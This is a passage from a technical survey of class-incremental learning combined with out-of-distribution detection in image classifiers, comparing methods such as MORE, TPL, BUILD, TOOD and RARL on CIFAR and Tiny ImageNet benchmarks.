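The first head is at a disadvantage because no other tasks exist when it trains. MORE therefore updates the old heads after each new task. It keeps the features fixed and retrains each old head on stored images from its own task, using stored images from other tasks and a sample of the new task's images as "unknown" examples.

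MORE also multiplies each head's probabilities by a measure of how close the image is to that task's classes:

s_k(x) = max_i 1 / MD(x, class i of task k)

MD is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the image's features lie from the class mean and gives less weight to directions in which the features vary widely. On CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks, accuracy averaged over all stages was 75.8% without either addition, 80.3% with back-updating, 80.8% with the distance factor and 81.6% with both.

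Kim and colleagues' earlier comparison of 13 methods on one pretrained network also included MORE. The comparison used five splits of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with a buffer of 200 images for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for the others. MORE's average final accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 68.3% for PASS, which stores no images, and 66.9% for DER++. MORE's lead was nearly 5 points on Tiny ImageNet in ten tasks, but half a point on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, well within the variation between runs.

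When the buffer was halved, DER++ lost 4.7 points and MORE lost 0.2, which shows how differently the two kinds of system use it. A few dozen images of cats may be too few to preserve everything a network has learned about cats, but enough to train the truck head to reject images that aren't trucks.

MORE can also flag classes it has never learned, because an image that scores low with every head probably belongs to none of the learned tasks. Kim and colleagues treated the classes of later tasks as unknown and measured an average AUROC of 82.2% for MORE, compared with 80.5% for HAT, which used the same pretrained network but was not trained to reject images. MORE was almost 9 points more accurate than HAT on learned classes but less than 2 points better at detecting unlearned ones. This would be expected if the stored images help each head separate its task only from other learned tasks.

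### Scoring a task against the other learned tasks

*Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* (Lin, Shao and colleagues, 2023) argues that ordinary unknown detectors are unsuitable for choosing a task. These detectors measure only how typical an image is of the known data, because nobody can sample everything outside that data. In task prediction, however, the alternatives are the other learned tasks, and a replay buffer holds samples of those. The paper's system, TPL, therefore scores task t for an image x by the ratio p_t(x)/p_o(x), where p_t is the density of the task's own data and p_o is the density of all the other tasks' data.

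Their example has a single feature, whose values centre on 0 for every task. The standard deviation is 1 for task t and 0.1 for the other tasks. An image at 0 has the highest possible density under task t, but its density under the other tasks is ten times as high. An image at 1 has a lower density under task t but almost none under the others. A detector that used only p_t, the density under task t, would wrongly rank the image at 0 as more likely to belong to task t than the image at 1.

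The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis tests, implies that rejecting x when this ratio is low catches at least as many foreign images as any other test with the same rate of false rejections. Lin and colleagues prove that the ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC for separating task t from the rest.

The theorem concerns many images and one task, but a classifier has to choose among many tasks for one image. A better reason for using the ratio here is that HAT gives each task its own features, and densities over different features are not comparable. Doubling a feature's range halves both p_t and p_o but leaves their ratio unchanged. If all tasks shared one set of features and the densities were exact, dividing by p_o would not change which task scored highest.

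TPL estimates the logarithm of the ratio, up to a constant, as

β₂·D_t(x) + d(x, B_o)

D_t(x) is the inverse of the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class of task t, and d(x, B_o) is a nearest-neighbour distance to the stored images of all the other tasks. An image scores high if it is close to the task's classes and far from everything in the buffer that belongs elsewhere. TPL then combines this with the head's highest raw class score, L_t(x):

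S_t(x) = log( exp(β₁·L_t(x)) + exp(β₂·D_t(x) + d(x, B_o)) )

The combined score is high if either part is high. Lin and colleagues put the parts on a common scale by setting β₁ and β₂ from averages over each task's training data. This scaling matters because the neglected constants can differ between tasks.

A softmax over S_t(x)/0.05 gives the task probabilities. Dividing by 0.05 magnifies the differences between scores, so scores of 2.0 and 1.9 become probabilities of 88% and 12%. TPL multiplies each task's probability by the within-task probability of each class, as in the decomposition by Kim and colleagues. TPL also trains its heads with an extra output for stored images but ignores that output at test time.

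Lin and colleagues compared TPL with 17 baselines, using MORE's pretrained network, buffer sizes and five splits. TPL's final accuracy averaged 76.2%, compared with 73.7% for ROW, the system that accompanied the learnability proof, and 71.6% for MORE. Training on all classes at once reached 81.3%. HAT's heads reached 63.4% without the new scores, 71.3% with only the likelihood ratio, 68.7% with only the raw class score, and 76.2% with both. Halving the buffer lowered TPL's accuracy by 0.7 points.

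The earlier systems did less well in their comparison without pretraining. DynaER, which adds a new feature extractor for every task, averaged 54.2%, ahead of ROW at 53.1% and MORE at 51.2%. TPL was still ahead of all three, at 57.5%.

Lin and colleagues also tried 20 existing detectors on networks trained with HAT and found a linear relationship between AUROC and accuracy. The relationship was much looser when Kim and colleagues compared different continual learning methods. Lin and colleagues probably found a tighter relationship because they kept the learning method fixed, so within-task accuracy hardly changed from one detector to the next.

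TPL's score is poorly suited to detecting inputs from outside all the tasks. If an image of a chair is far from the buffered images of every task, for example, the distance term raises its score for every task. This does no harm when the answer must be one of the learned classes, as in the main experiments, but a system that also has to reject unknown inputs would need a different score.

### Batch normalization and an "unknown" output

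*Class Incremental Learning with Task-Specific Batch Normalization and Out-of-Distribution Detection* replaces the masks with a simpler form of protection. Batch normalization is a standard step in convolutional networks that rescales each feature map z:

q = γ(z − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature map, and γ and β are learned. The method keeps the convolutions of a pretrained network fixed and gives each task its own normalization parameters and head. In ResNet-18, a common small network, that means about 15,000 normalization parameters per task, compared with 11 million in the convolutions.

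Each head has an "unknown" output trained, as in MORE, on stored images of old tasks. At test time, MORE compares all classes of all heads, whereas this method selects the head with the lowest "unknown" probability and then predicts that head's highest-scoring class.

The method depends on a second training stage that retrains all the heads on a balanced set of stored images. Without this stage, task prediction accuracy on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks fell to 10%. The first head had not been trained on any examples of "unknown", so its "unknown" probability stayed at zero and the system chose the first task for every image. With the second stage, the system chose the right task for 72.8% of images and the right class within it for 95.6% of those, for a final accuracy of 69.6%.

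The experiments used a ResNet-18 pretrained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and covered two natural-image datasets and two medical ones. On CIFAR-100, with 2,000 stored images, MORE remained 0.3 points ahead of the newer method with both ten and 20 tasks. The newer method scored higher on the other three datasets: 42.3% against MORE's 37.7% on 200 bird species (ten tasks, 400 stored images), 73.3% against 66.1% on pathology slides (seven tasks, 80 stored images), and 49.9% against 39.7% on skin lesions (40 stored images). The paper attributes MORE's weaker medical results partly to overfitting on small training sets. A later revision also compares the method with systems from 2025. The best of these, VBM-TCIL, scored 68.1% on CIFAR-100 with ten tasks.

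Splitting CIFAR-100 into more tasks made task prediction harder and within-task prediction easier. When the number of tasks rose from 10 to 50, task-prediction accuracy fell from 72.8% to 68.5%, within-task accuracy rose from 95.6% to 99.5%, and final accuracy dropped by only 1.4 points. DER++ lost almost 14 points over the same range.

### Task prediction without a buffer

Stored images cannot be used in these ways where rules forbid keeping old data. *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tests whether stored images are necessary. Its system, BUILD, has the same transformer, adapters and masks as MORE, but trains each head only on its own task. It has no "unknown" output and does not update old heads. It detects unknown inputs only at test time, using scores computed from the trained network.

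One of these scores is the energy, which is log Σ_j exp(z_j) when its sign is reversed so that higher means more familiar. Here z_j are the head's raw class scores. Unlike softmax, the energy retains their overall level. For example, the sign-reversed energy is about 6 for class scores of 6 and 1, and about −94 for class scores of −94 and −99. BUILD can also multiply a score by MORE's distance factor. Before computing the score, it can adjust the network's activations with ReAct, which caps unusually high activations, or with two similar methods, DICE and SCALE.

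The next table compares the paper's rerun of MORE, which kept its original score, with BUILD using energy and the distance factor but not adjusting the activations. AUROC measures how well each system detects classes from later tasks, which it had not yet learned.

| Benchmark | MORE accuracy | BUILD accuracy | MORE AUROC | BUILD AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 90.2% | 89.8% | 89.9% | 90.4% |
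| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 70.4% | 73.5% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 69.9% | 69.0% | 80.0% | 78.4% |

Neither system is clearly better, but BUILD took about half as long to train. Removing the stored images barely changed the detection of unlearned classes, which supports the suspicion that the images mainly help to separate learned tasks from one another. Of the adjustments to the activations, SCALE changed BUILD's figures by at most 0.3 points, and DICE usually lowered them.

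The paper also emphasizes that BUILD is more stable than MORE. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, BUILD's accuracy averaged 67.8% over 16 combinations of scores and adjustments, compared with 46.3% for MORE. That average includes combinations that nobody would choose for MORE, such as plain energy, which lowered its accuracy to 4.7%. The result still shows that MORE's score must suit its training, so a user can't simply swap in a newer detector.

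The experiments with task-specific normalization seem to contradict BUILD. In those experiments, six detectors applied after training chose the right task for 57% to 61% of images, far below the 72.8% for the trained "unknown" output. None of the six used the distance to the class means, which in BUILD raised accuracy from 62.9% to 71.5% with softmax and from 69.4% to 73.5% with energy. The two networks also differ, but the lack of this distance may explain much of the disagreement.

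Although the method is "buffer-free", it still stores statistics about the old data. The distance factor requires a mean for each class and a covariance matrix for each task. With the transformer's 384 features, each matrix has 147,456 entries. At four bytes per entry, the matrices for ten tasks take up 5.9 megabytes, about as much as 2,000 uncompressed CIFAR images. The privacy benefit is more convincing than the storage saving, since these statistics contain no individual photographs.

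### Capacity, computing time and borrowed knowledge

Masks prevent forgetting by reserving units for earlier tasks, which leaves less of the network for later ones. HAT with CSI had used 99.6% of the network's capacity after ten tasks of CIFAR-100. In a separate run with 20 tasks, it used only 50.7%, probably because Kim and colleagues had more than doubled the penalty on using new units. A full network can still train a new head on the old units, but it can't adjust the weights between them. Adding units removes this limit, but the model then grows with the number of tasks.

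Training with CSI is slow because it turns every image into eight. Five tasks of CIFAR-10 took almost 29 hours on one graphics card. Testing also takes a lot of computation, because the correct mask isn't known in advance and the system has to try each one. With ten tasks and four orientations, HAT with CSI needs 40 passes through the network to classify one image.

The method with task-specific normalization also sends each image through every task's version of the network, but its measured test time rose only from 5.2 milliseconds with ten tasks to 6.3 milliseconds with 50, presumably because the hardware ran the versions in parallel. Training time grew more. Retraining all the heads after the last task took 27 minutes with ten tasks and 96 minutes with 50.

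Pretraining affects the accuracy figures more than any of these costs. ImageNet contains many of the classes in the usual benchmarks, so a network pretrained on all of it has already learned to tell apart classes that the test presents as new. For MORE, Kim and colleagues removed 389 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes because they resembled classes in the test datasets, and TPL and BUILD followed them. Lin and colleagues also measured TPL with the full set:

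| Benchmark | TPL, 611 classes | TPL, all 1,000 | Joint training, 611 classes | Joint training, all 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 92.3% | 94.9% | 95.8% | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 76.5% | 82.4% | 82.8% | 83.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 10 tasks | 67.2% | 83.9% | 72.5% | 85.7% |

On Tiny ImageNet, whose classes all come from ImageNet, TPL gained almost 17 points. On CIFAR-100 it gained 6 points while joint training gained less than 1, which nearly closed the gap between them. Some of the improvement may come from the larger amount of pretraining data. But the pattern suggests that overlap with the pretraining classes helps most with separating classes that never appear together in training, which is the problem these systems are meant to solve. The ResNet-18 in the experiments with task-specific normalization was pretrained on all 1,000 classes, so its CIFAR-100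 results may benefit in the same way.

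## How sequential training weakens the detection of unknowns

Masks and frozen networks keep an old task's features unchanged, so a detector fitted to cats and dogs still works after the system has learned trucks. Most continual learning methods instead let each task change the whole network, which changes the features the detector relies on. Suppose a detector uses a single feature. Cats have values around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the detector rejects anything more than 2 away from the stored mean, which excludes about 5% of cats. Training on trucks then shifts the cats' values to around 1.5. If the classifier's last layer adapts to the shift, it can still label every cat correctly. But a detector that keeps the old mean of 0 rejects 31% of cats and accepts any unknown image with a value near 0.

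### Known, forgotten and unknown images

Aljundi, Olmeda Reino and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Novelty Detection*, made an early study of how existing detectors cope with such changes. After each task, they divided the test images into three sets:

- Known images belong to classes learned so far, and the model classifies them correctly.
- Forgotten images belong to earlier tasks. The model classified them correctly when it had just learned the task, but no longer does.
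- Unknown images belong to tasks that the model has not yet learned.

Because the known set contains only correctly classified images, wrong answers cannot explain a decline in separating known from unknown.

Their harder sequence split Tiny ImageNet into ten tasks. The easier one used a different dataset for each of eight tasks, including flowers, cars, letters and house numbers. They tested plain sequential training, LwF and a weight-penalty method called MAS with the task given at test time. They also tested two replay methods without task labels, storing 25 or 50 images per class. The four detectors were the highest softmax probability, ODIN, the Mahalanobis distance and a variational autoencoder.

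On Tiny ImageNet, the softmax score detected unknowns best. At the last evaluation, with plain sequential training, its AUROC was 64% for known images from earlier tasks and 80% for those from the latest task. LwF and MAS, which protect the old classes, raised the AUROC for earlier tasks to 77% and 75%, respectively. But they also made the new classes harder to tell from unknowns, lowering the AUROC for the latest task to 77% and 74%.

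The Mahalanobis distance and the autoencoder did considerably worse. Aljundi and colleagues did not update the means and covariances of old tasks, so these became outdated, and the autoencoder suffered from forgetting. The softmax score needs no stored statistics and benefits directly from whatever the continual learning method does to protect the classifier's output.

They also measured how well each detector could separate forgotten images from known and unknown ones, using the error rate at the best possible threshold, where 50% is chance. Late in the Tiny ImageNet sequence, the softmax score separated forgotten from unknown images with an error of 40% to 49%. Separating forgotten from known images was easier, with errors of 16% to 36% at the end. (These measurements contradict the paper's conclusion, which names known and forgotten images as the hard pair.) A system that rejects a forgotten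 cat avoids a wrong answer, but it may then treat cats as a new class. On the eight separate datasets, where unknown images looked very different, ODIN separated forgotten from unknown images with an error of 1% to 4%.

With replay of 25 stored images per class, the softmax score's AUROC over the Tiny ImageNet sequence unexpectedly averaged higher for earlier tasks (78.4%) than for the latest one (70.5%). Aljundi and colleagues attribute this kind of gap to the difficulty of learning new classes while rehearsing old ones. They also count only correctly classified images as "known", which may widen the gap because the old images that the model still classifies correctly are probably the easiest.

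### Why old classes start to look unknown

A classifier's scores for cat photographs can fall without changing its answer. Suppose that, after training on trucks, it scores a cat photograph 2 for cat, −1 for dog and 0 for truck. It still answers "cat", with 84% confidence. It scores a photograph of a chair 0 for cat, −1 for dog and 3 for truck, so it answers "truck" with 94% confidence. The energy, again with its sign reversed, is 2.2 for the cat and 3.1 for the chair. Confidence and energy therefore both rank the chair as more familiar than the cat. An accuracy test would not reveal this problem, because it doesn't compare the cat's scores with the chair's.

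The benchmark *OpenCIL* found this pattern in trained models, including iCaRL, which replays stored images and classifies a new image by the nearest class mean. On CIFAR-100, iCaRL often gave images of old classes lower confidence than images from datasets it had never seen. It also tended to be most confident about unknown images when it assigned them to the newest classes. Both tendencies grew stronger as it learned more tasks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* found a similar bias in a recent model built on a frozen pretrained network. That model accepted unknown images as known much more often when the known images came from older tasks.

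Aljundi and colleagues found that detection may weaken because of changes in the length of the feature vectors. After the first task, known images had longer vectors than unknown ones, but this difference disappeared in later stages. A class score is the product of the feature vector and the class's weights, so a shorter vector gives a lower score even if its direction still matches the right class.

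*TOOD* (ElAraby, Nashed and Paull, 2026) tracked the scores of one iCaRL model through five CIFAR-10 tasks. The average energy of images from the first task fell from about 18 just after the model learned them to about 6 at the end, while unknown images scored between 6 and 8. The AUROC for the first task dropped by 35 points, although accuracy on that task remained high. The paper calls this the confidence gap. It argues that replay preserves the order of the class scores for an old image but does not constrain their overall level, and that training on new classes raises the scores for those classes.

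ElAraby and colleagues also compared several continual learning methods to see whether changes in the features predicted losses in accuracy and in detection. The correlation was 0.88 for accuracy but only 0.37 for detection, which was not statistically significant. They conclude that the two losses have different mechanisms. However, the reported p-value of 0.27 implies that they compared only about 11 methods, and with so few, the true correlation for detection could be anywhere from slightly negative to almost 0.8. The iCaRL model's falling scores are stronger evidence for their explanation, because its detection failed while its accuracy held.

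Detectors that use distances have a further problem, which ElAraby and colleagues call manifold crowding. New classes fill some of the empty space in the feature space, so unknown images end up closer to known ones. Over the same kind of five-task sequence, the median distance from an unknown image to the nearest known one shrank by about 28%, although the features of old classes hardly moved. Some crowding would presumably occur in a jointly trained network too, since it also has to fit more classes into the same space.

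The confidence gap can be partly reversed. TOOD computes a separate energy over each task's classes, adjusts it using stored images from that task, and takes the highest result. Rescaling every score in the same way would not help, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A simplified version of TOOD would subtract each task's average energy. Suppose this average is 2 for stored cats and dogs and 8 for stored trucks. The cat's energy over the cat and dog classes is 2.05, which is 0.05 above average. The chair's energy is 1.7 below the cat and dog average and 5 below the truck average, so its highest result is −1.7, and the cat now ranks above it.

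In the iCaRL example, this correction recovered most of the 35 points without retraining. At least one version of TOOD ranked first or second in eight of ten comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It helped most where the confidence gap was large, but it could not restore the distances lost to crowding.

### Fifteen methods and fourteen detectors

Gupta and colleagues made a much broader comparison in December 2025, pairing 15 continual learning methods with 14 detectors for 210 combinations. They then added three training techniques meant to improve detection to six of the methods and ran all the detectors again, which brought the total to 462. Every model was a ResNet-32, a small convolutional network, and learned CIFAR-100 in 5, 10 or 20 tasks. Methods with a buffer stored 2,000 images. After each task, the classes of all later tasks served as unknowns. The researchers repeated each experiment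 with three class orders and averaged the AUROC over the stages.

The highest softmax probability, the highest raw class score, the energy and the entropy were the simplest scores and the most reliable. The Mahalanobis distance and OpenMax, which fits Weibull curves around the average class scores, did much worse with almost every method. The Mahalanobis distance did best with iCaRL, where its AUROC was 12 points higher than with joint training. Gupta and colleagues suggest that iCaRL's use of class means may make its features more suitable for distance-based detectors.

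The table gives the AUROC of the softmax score for the six methods studied further. Accuracy is the average over all stages of the ten-task sequence, so it is higher than the final accuracy. ER-ACE is a variant of replay designed to reduce abrupt changes to old features.

| Method | Accuracy, 10 tasks | AUROC, 5 tasks | AUROC, 10 tasks | AUROC, 20 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint training | 76.3% | 74.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% |
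| BiC | 62.0% | 68.0% | 64.7% | 62.7% |
| DynamicER | 59.6% | 63.9% | 58.3% | 54.0% |
| iCaRL | 57.7% | 67.7% | 62.8% | 56.1% |
| ER-ACE | 57.2% | 68.1% | 65.5% | 64.3% |
| Plain replay | 54.4% | 67.2% | 64.8% | 63.9% |
| LwF | 45.6% | 65.4% | 61.3% | 56.7% |

Even joint training reached an AUROC of only about 74%, which means much of the difficulty exists without any forgetting. With ten tasks, sequential training lowered AUROC by another 9 to 16 points. Splitting the data into more tasks did not hurt joint training, but it lowered the AUROC of every other method, and DynamicER came close to chance with 20 tasks.

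A method's accuracy was a poor predictor of how well it detected unknowns. BiC was almost 8 points more accurate than plain replay with ten tasks, but their AUROCs were nearly identical. LwF was 14 points less accurate than DynamicER but detected unknowns better. For the same reason, pairing the most accurate method with the detector that did best under joint training did not guarantee the best combination. Gupta and colleagues conclude that a strong continual learning method is necessary but not sufficient for good detection. "Necessary" seems too strong, since some weaker methods detected unknowns as well as BiC or better.

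They found that six replay methods (ER-ACE, BiC, iCaRL, DER, IL2M and plain replay) gave the best compromises between accuracy and detection, particularly when they used the energy or the highest raw class score to detect unknowns.

### Training the classifier to be less confident

The three training techniques change the classifier. LogitNorm normalises the length of each vector of class scores during training, so the network cannot reduce its loss just by making all its scores larger. Outlier exposure adds images from outside the known classes and trains the network to spread its confidence evenly across the known classes for those images. PixMix mixes the training images with pictures of fractals.

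The next table shows each technique's effect on accuracy, in points, and then on the softmax score's AUROC, for ten tasks.

| Method | LogitNorm | Outlier exposure | PixMix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain replay | +2.4 / +3.7 | −0.3 / +6.9 | +2.1 / +3.2 |
| ER-ACE | 0.0 / +0.6 | −6.5 / +0.6 | −2.1 / +0.3 |
| BiC | −24.3 / +2.2 | −6.2 / +7.4 | +1.2 / +3.3 |
| iCaRL | −16.5 / −0.4 | −32.8 / −7.6 | +4.3 / +3.0 |
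| LwF | −3.1 / −0.8 | −19.3 / −2.0 | +1.7 / +3.0 |
| DynamicER | +0.1 / +0.6 | +6.9 / +2.5 | +4.4 / +1.6 |

PixMix was the safest choice, since it improved detection for all six methods and accuracy for all but ER-ACE. Outlier exposure brought plain replay and BiC to an AUROC of about 72%, within 3 points of ordinary joint training. But it more than halved iCaRL's accuracy and worsened its detection.

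The gains from outlier exposure may also be hard to reproduce elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues used 300,000 outlier images from Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-100. These images resemble the later classes in size and style. A hospital or a carmaker may have no comparable collection. The simple scores remained the strongest detectors after all three kinds of training.

### Unknown images from other datasets

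In 2024, *OpenCIL* tested 15 detectors with four continual learning methods: iCaRL, BiC, WA and FOSTER. WA corrects the bias towards new classes by adjusting their weights, and FOSTER adds parameters for new tasks. The unknown images came from six other datasets instead of later tasks. With CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, the average AUROC over all detectors ranged from 69% for BiC to 75% for FOSTER.

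The average FPR95 of the four methods was 78% to 84% on CIFAR-100 and 89% to 90% on ImageNet. Even the best combination in the ten-task CIFAR-100 test accepted almost three-quarters of the unknown images as known. Gupta and colleagues define FPR95 but report no values for it.

Accuracy and detection both fell as the models learned more tasks. Detection dropped quickly at first and then levelled off, while accuracy continued to fall. Gupta and colleagues cite this as early evidence that the two decline together. Accuracy and detection tended to fall in both benchmarks, but *OpenCIL* also found that the more accurate method is not always the better detector. On ImageNet, WA was more accurate than BiC (52.2% against 49.6%) but had a lower average AUROC (67.0% against 69.4%).

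The choice of unknown images seems to matter more in long task sequences. Both benchmarks ran BiC on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-32, 2,000 stored images and the softmax score. With five tasks, BiC's AUROC was 69.7% for images from other datasets and 68.0% for later classes. With 20 tasks, it was 68.7% and 62.7%, although the BiC model tested by Gupta and colleagues was the more accurate of the two. A test that takes its unknown images only from other datasets could therefore miss much of the decline.

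*OpenCIL* also introduced a detector, BER, which trains an extra classifier on the frozen features. BER blends images from different new classes to make artificial unknowns, and blends stored old images with new ones to make extra examples of the old classes. It does not make artificial unknowns from old images because stored images usually lie near the centre of their class, so blends of them would make the class boundary too tight. For iCaRL on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, BER raised the AUROC from 70.4% with the energy score to 74.2%, and lowered FPR95 from 83.7% to 78.9%.

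### Why OpenMax failed where OpenVAE succeeded

The benchmark by Gupta and colleagues seems to contradict the results for OpenVAE. When Mundt and colleagues trained a model on clothing, their extreme-value boundary detected unknown images far better than entropy did. In the newer benchmark, entropy was among the best scores for detecting unknowns and OpenMax was among the worst.

The benchmark involved sequential training and unknown classes from the same dataset, while the clothing test involved neither. These differences probably matter more than OpenVAE's decoder, because OpenMax also beat entropy in the clothing test without a decoder.

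After each task, Gupta and colleagues add statistics for the new task but do not recompute those of earlier tasks, which can therefore go stale, like the stored mean for cats. OpenVAE instead refits its old boundaries to generated examples. The Mahalanobis distance works well in MORE and BUILD, perhaps because their masks keep the features of old tasks fixed, so the stored statistics do not go stale.

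*OpenCIL* provides indirect evidence that fresh statistics help. Some detectors need training examples, and at each step *OpenCIL* gives them the stored images and the current task's images. One of these detectors, NNGuide, adjusts a confidence score according to an image's nearest neighbours among the examples. On the ten-task versions of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it had a lower FPR95 than the energy score for all four methods. Its AUROC was higher in six of the eight cases. The improvements were mostly small, but they show that a feature-based detector does not necessarily fail under sequential training.

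Refitting OpenMax from a buffer would be harder. Before the last of ten tasks, a buffer of 2,000 images holds about 22 for each of the 90 classes learned so far. OpenMax uses the 20 largest distances per class, so it would use nearly every stored image, including typical ones. OpenVAE can generate as many examples as it needs, but they may cover too small a part of each class.

Stale statistics may not be the whole explanation. The Mahalanobis distance did 12 points worse with joint training than with iCaRL, although joint training hardly forgets. Joint training still changes the features from stage to stage, so old statistics could go stale there too if the benchmark didn't update them. If it did update them, the distance must be poorly suited to the features of an ordinary classifier on this dataset.

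Researchers could settle the question by refitting OpenMax and the Mahalanobis distance after every task and running OpenVAE on the same sequence, with later classes as unknowns. The benchmark does not include OpenVAE, and nobody appears to have published this comparison.

### Forgetting caused by a few altered pixels

Protection against forgetting can also fail for known classes when the training images differ slightly from those the model sees later. In *Out-of-distribution forgetting*, Guo, Chen and Yu (2023) trained networks on one handwritten digit at a time using OWM, a method that restricts how later training can change the weights. They added a faint four-pixel square to the corner of 90% of the training images of the digit 3, but not to the test images.

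Just after the network learned the digit 3, its accuracy on clean 3s was 92.9%, compared with 99.5% for a network trained without the squares. After the networks had learned all ten digits in sequence, the figures were 51.9% and 89.3%. Accuracy on the other digits barely changed, and the squares did little harm when a network learned all the digits together. Most of the damage therefore appeared during later tasks, and testing the network right after it learned the 3s would not have revealed it.

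Guo and colleagues suggest that the network had partly learned to recognise a 3 by its square. OWM then protected this feature but left the features of a clean 3 more exposed to change when the network learned 5 and 8. Replay was also vulnerable. On CIFAR-10, iCaRL's final accuracy on the altered class fell from 68.9% to 55.1% when half of that class's training images had a single changed pixel or a small square. A method with separate parameters for each task showed no such loss. Guo and colleagues' name for this loss of accuracy on a known class is almost the same as "OOD forgetting", which ElAraby and colleagues use for the decline in detecting unknowns.

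A rejection class greatly reduced the problem. Guo and colleagues added an eleventh output and trained it on random noise before training the network on the first digit. The final accuracy on clean 3s was then 85.2%, even though the training images contained the squares. They tested this only with OWM on handwritten digits and call the result preliminary. Still, in this case, training a network to reject unfamiliar inputs also protected a known class from forgetting. The theorems of Kim and colleagues neither require nor predict this benefit.

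## Keeping the boundary in place with pretrained models and fixed geometry

A boundary fitted to the features of cats and dogs becomes inaccurate when training on trucks changes those features. The boundary would stay accurate longer if the features and the positions of the classes moved less. Some researchers therefore train networks to learn features that later tasks can reuse, or fix each class's position before the class arrives. Many recent systems freeze a large pretrained network and train only a small part on top of it.

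### Features that later tasks can reuse

A network that has already learned the features the next task requires should need to change less. Xu and Kao (2025), in *Empirical Evidences for the Effects of Feature Diversity in Open Set Recognition*, tested this on drawings of coloured shapes, so that they knew which features each task required. One small network learned to tell blue circles from red rectangles, which it could do by colour alone. A second learned the same two classes plus red circles, so it also had to use shape. Each class had 100 training images.

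They then gave both networks five unknown combinations, such as green circles and pink ellipses, and measured the Mahalanobis distance from each image to the nearest known class. The network that had learned shape separated every unknown class from the known ones at least as well as the other network. Xu and Kao plot this result but give no numbers, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

The effect on learning new classes is clearer. Xu and Kao froze each network and trained only a new output layer. On green circles and green rectangles, which differ only in shape, accuracy was 70.5% for the first network and 87.3% for the second. Where colour was enough to separate the classes, the gap was 2 points. In a task that depended on the new ellipse shape, both networks reached 68.7%. In a task with pink ellipses, the first network reached 53.2% and the second 95.5%, which Xu and Kao attribute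 to the resemblance between pink ellipses and the red circles the second network had learned. That resemblance is also a drawback, because it puts pink ellipses close to a known class while they are still unknown.

The evidence on forgetting is weak. After learning the new task without any protection, the networks classified only about half of the old images correctly, so Xu and Kao compared the old and new features on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. For the two classes that both networks had learned, the second network kept more of its features in three of four tasks, but no value exceeded 0.022, so by this measure both networks had lost almost all of their old features. The second network had also trained on 50% more images, which may account for part of its advantage elsewhere.

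### Reserving a direction for every class

*Evolving from Unknown to Known* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) fixes the positions of all classes before training starts, including classes that have not yet arrived. Its method, retentive angular representation learning (RARL), gives each class a direction in feature space and compares directions by their cosine. The directions form an equiangular tight frame, in which every pair is the same angle apart and that angle is as wide as possible. Three directions in a plane, for example, are 120° apart. With K directions, the cosine between any two is −1/(K − 1).

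RARL uses as many directions as its network has features. The network, a ResNet-34, normally has 512 features, so RARL has room for 512 classes and the angle between any two directions is about 90.1°. Because all the angles are equal, a new class can take any unused direction.

Earlier methods with fixed directions included the unused ones in the softmax. If the third direction in the plane is reserved for trucks, every cat image then pushes the features away from both the dog direction and the reserved one. According to Yang and colleagues, unknown images end up in the narrow gap between cats and dogs as a result. RARL sums only over the classes learned so far:

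p(c) = exp(η cos(m_c, z)) / Σ_(k learned so far) exp(η cos(m_k, z))

Here z is the image's feature vector, m_c is the direction of class c, and η is a learned scale. Nothing now pushes features away from the reserved directions, so the features of unknown images can lie in the open space around them. When trucks become a known class, their features should already be near a reserved direction.

Leaving out the reserved directions also lets the features of known classes move away from their class directions. In the plane, as a cat's feature vector turns away from the dog direction, its loss keeps falling until the vector is 30° past the cat direction, on the side of the reserved direction. Adding trucks then pushes the cat features back. This overshoot shrinks as classes accumulate, to about 13° with 20 classes in 512 dimensions.

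RARL keeps each class compact by surrounding it with artificial neighbours. For example, it blends a cat image in equal parts with an average of images from the other classes in the batch, and assigns the result to a "virtual cat" class with its own learned direction. One loss trains the network to recognise virtual cats. Another pulls them towards their class's direction and pushes real cats and other virtual classes away from that direction.

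These pushes outnumber the pulls and would drive the virtual classes too far out. RARL therefore replaces each cosine in the second loss with (cos − a)/(1 − a), where a is a learned number between 0 and 1. If a is 0.2, a cosine of 0.6 becomes 0.5. This lower value makes the virtual cat appear further from its target, which strengthens the pull and weakens the pushes.

Later tasks have a different imbalance because the system stores only 20 images per old class. During training, RARL lowers the cosine for old classes, so a stored cat image has a higher loss than a new truck image when both are at the same angle from their class directions. A distillation term also penalises changes in the direction of each image's features.

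### Better accuracy, slightly better detection

Yang and colleagues trained RARL on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with the classes of the next task as unknowns. They report accuracy, AUROC and the open set classification rate (OSCR), summarised as the probability that the model classifies a random known image correctly and scores it above a random unknown one. The table gives averages over a CIFAR-100 sequence that starts with 20 classes and adds the rest in seven more tasks.

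| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | OSCR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RARL | 62.6% | 66.8% | 48.9% |
| LUCIR (cosine classifier, distillation and replay) | 57.2% | 64.2% | 44.6% |
| ARPL (designed for open set recognition) | 46.8% | 63.1% | 36.7% |
| Plain replay | 47.3% | 61.2% | 36.2% |
| DR (earlier method with fixed directions) | 49.2% | 59.4% | 35.6% |

DR also fixes its directions in advance, but it was slightly worse than plain replay at detecting unknowns. Fixing the directions is evidently not enough to keep the boundary in place, because the features can still drift around them.

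Across all four sequences, RARL's average accuracy was 4 to 5 points higher than LUCIR's, but its average AUROC was only 0.3 to 2.7 points higher. At the end of one Tiny ImageNet sequence, LUCIR was slightly better at detection, with an AUROC of 66.3% against 65.6%. RARL's higher OSCR therefore comes mostly from classifying known images more accurately.

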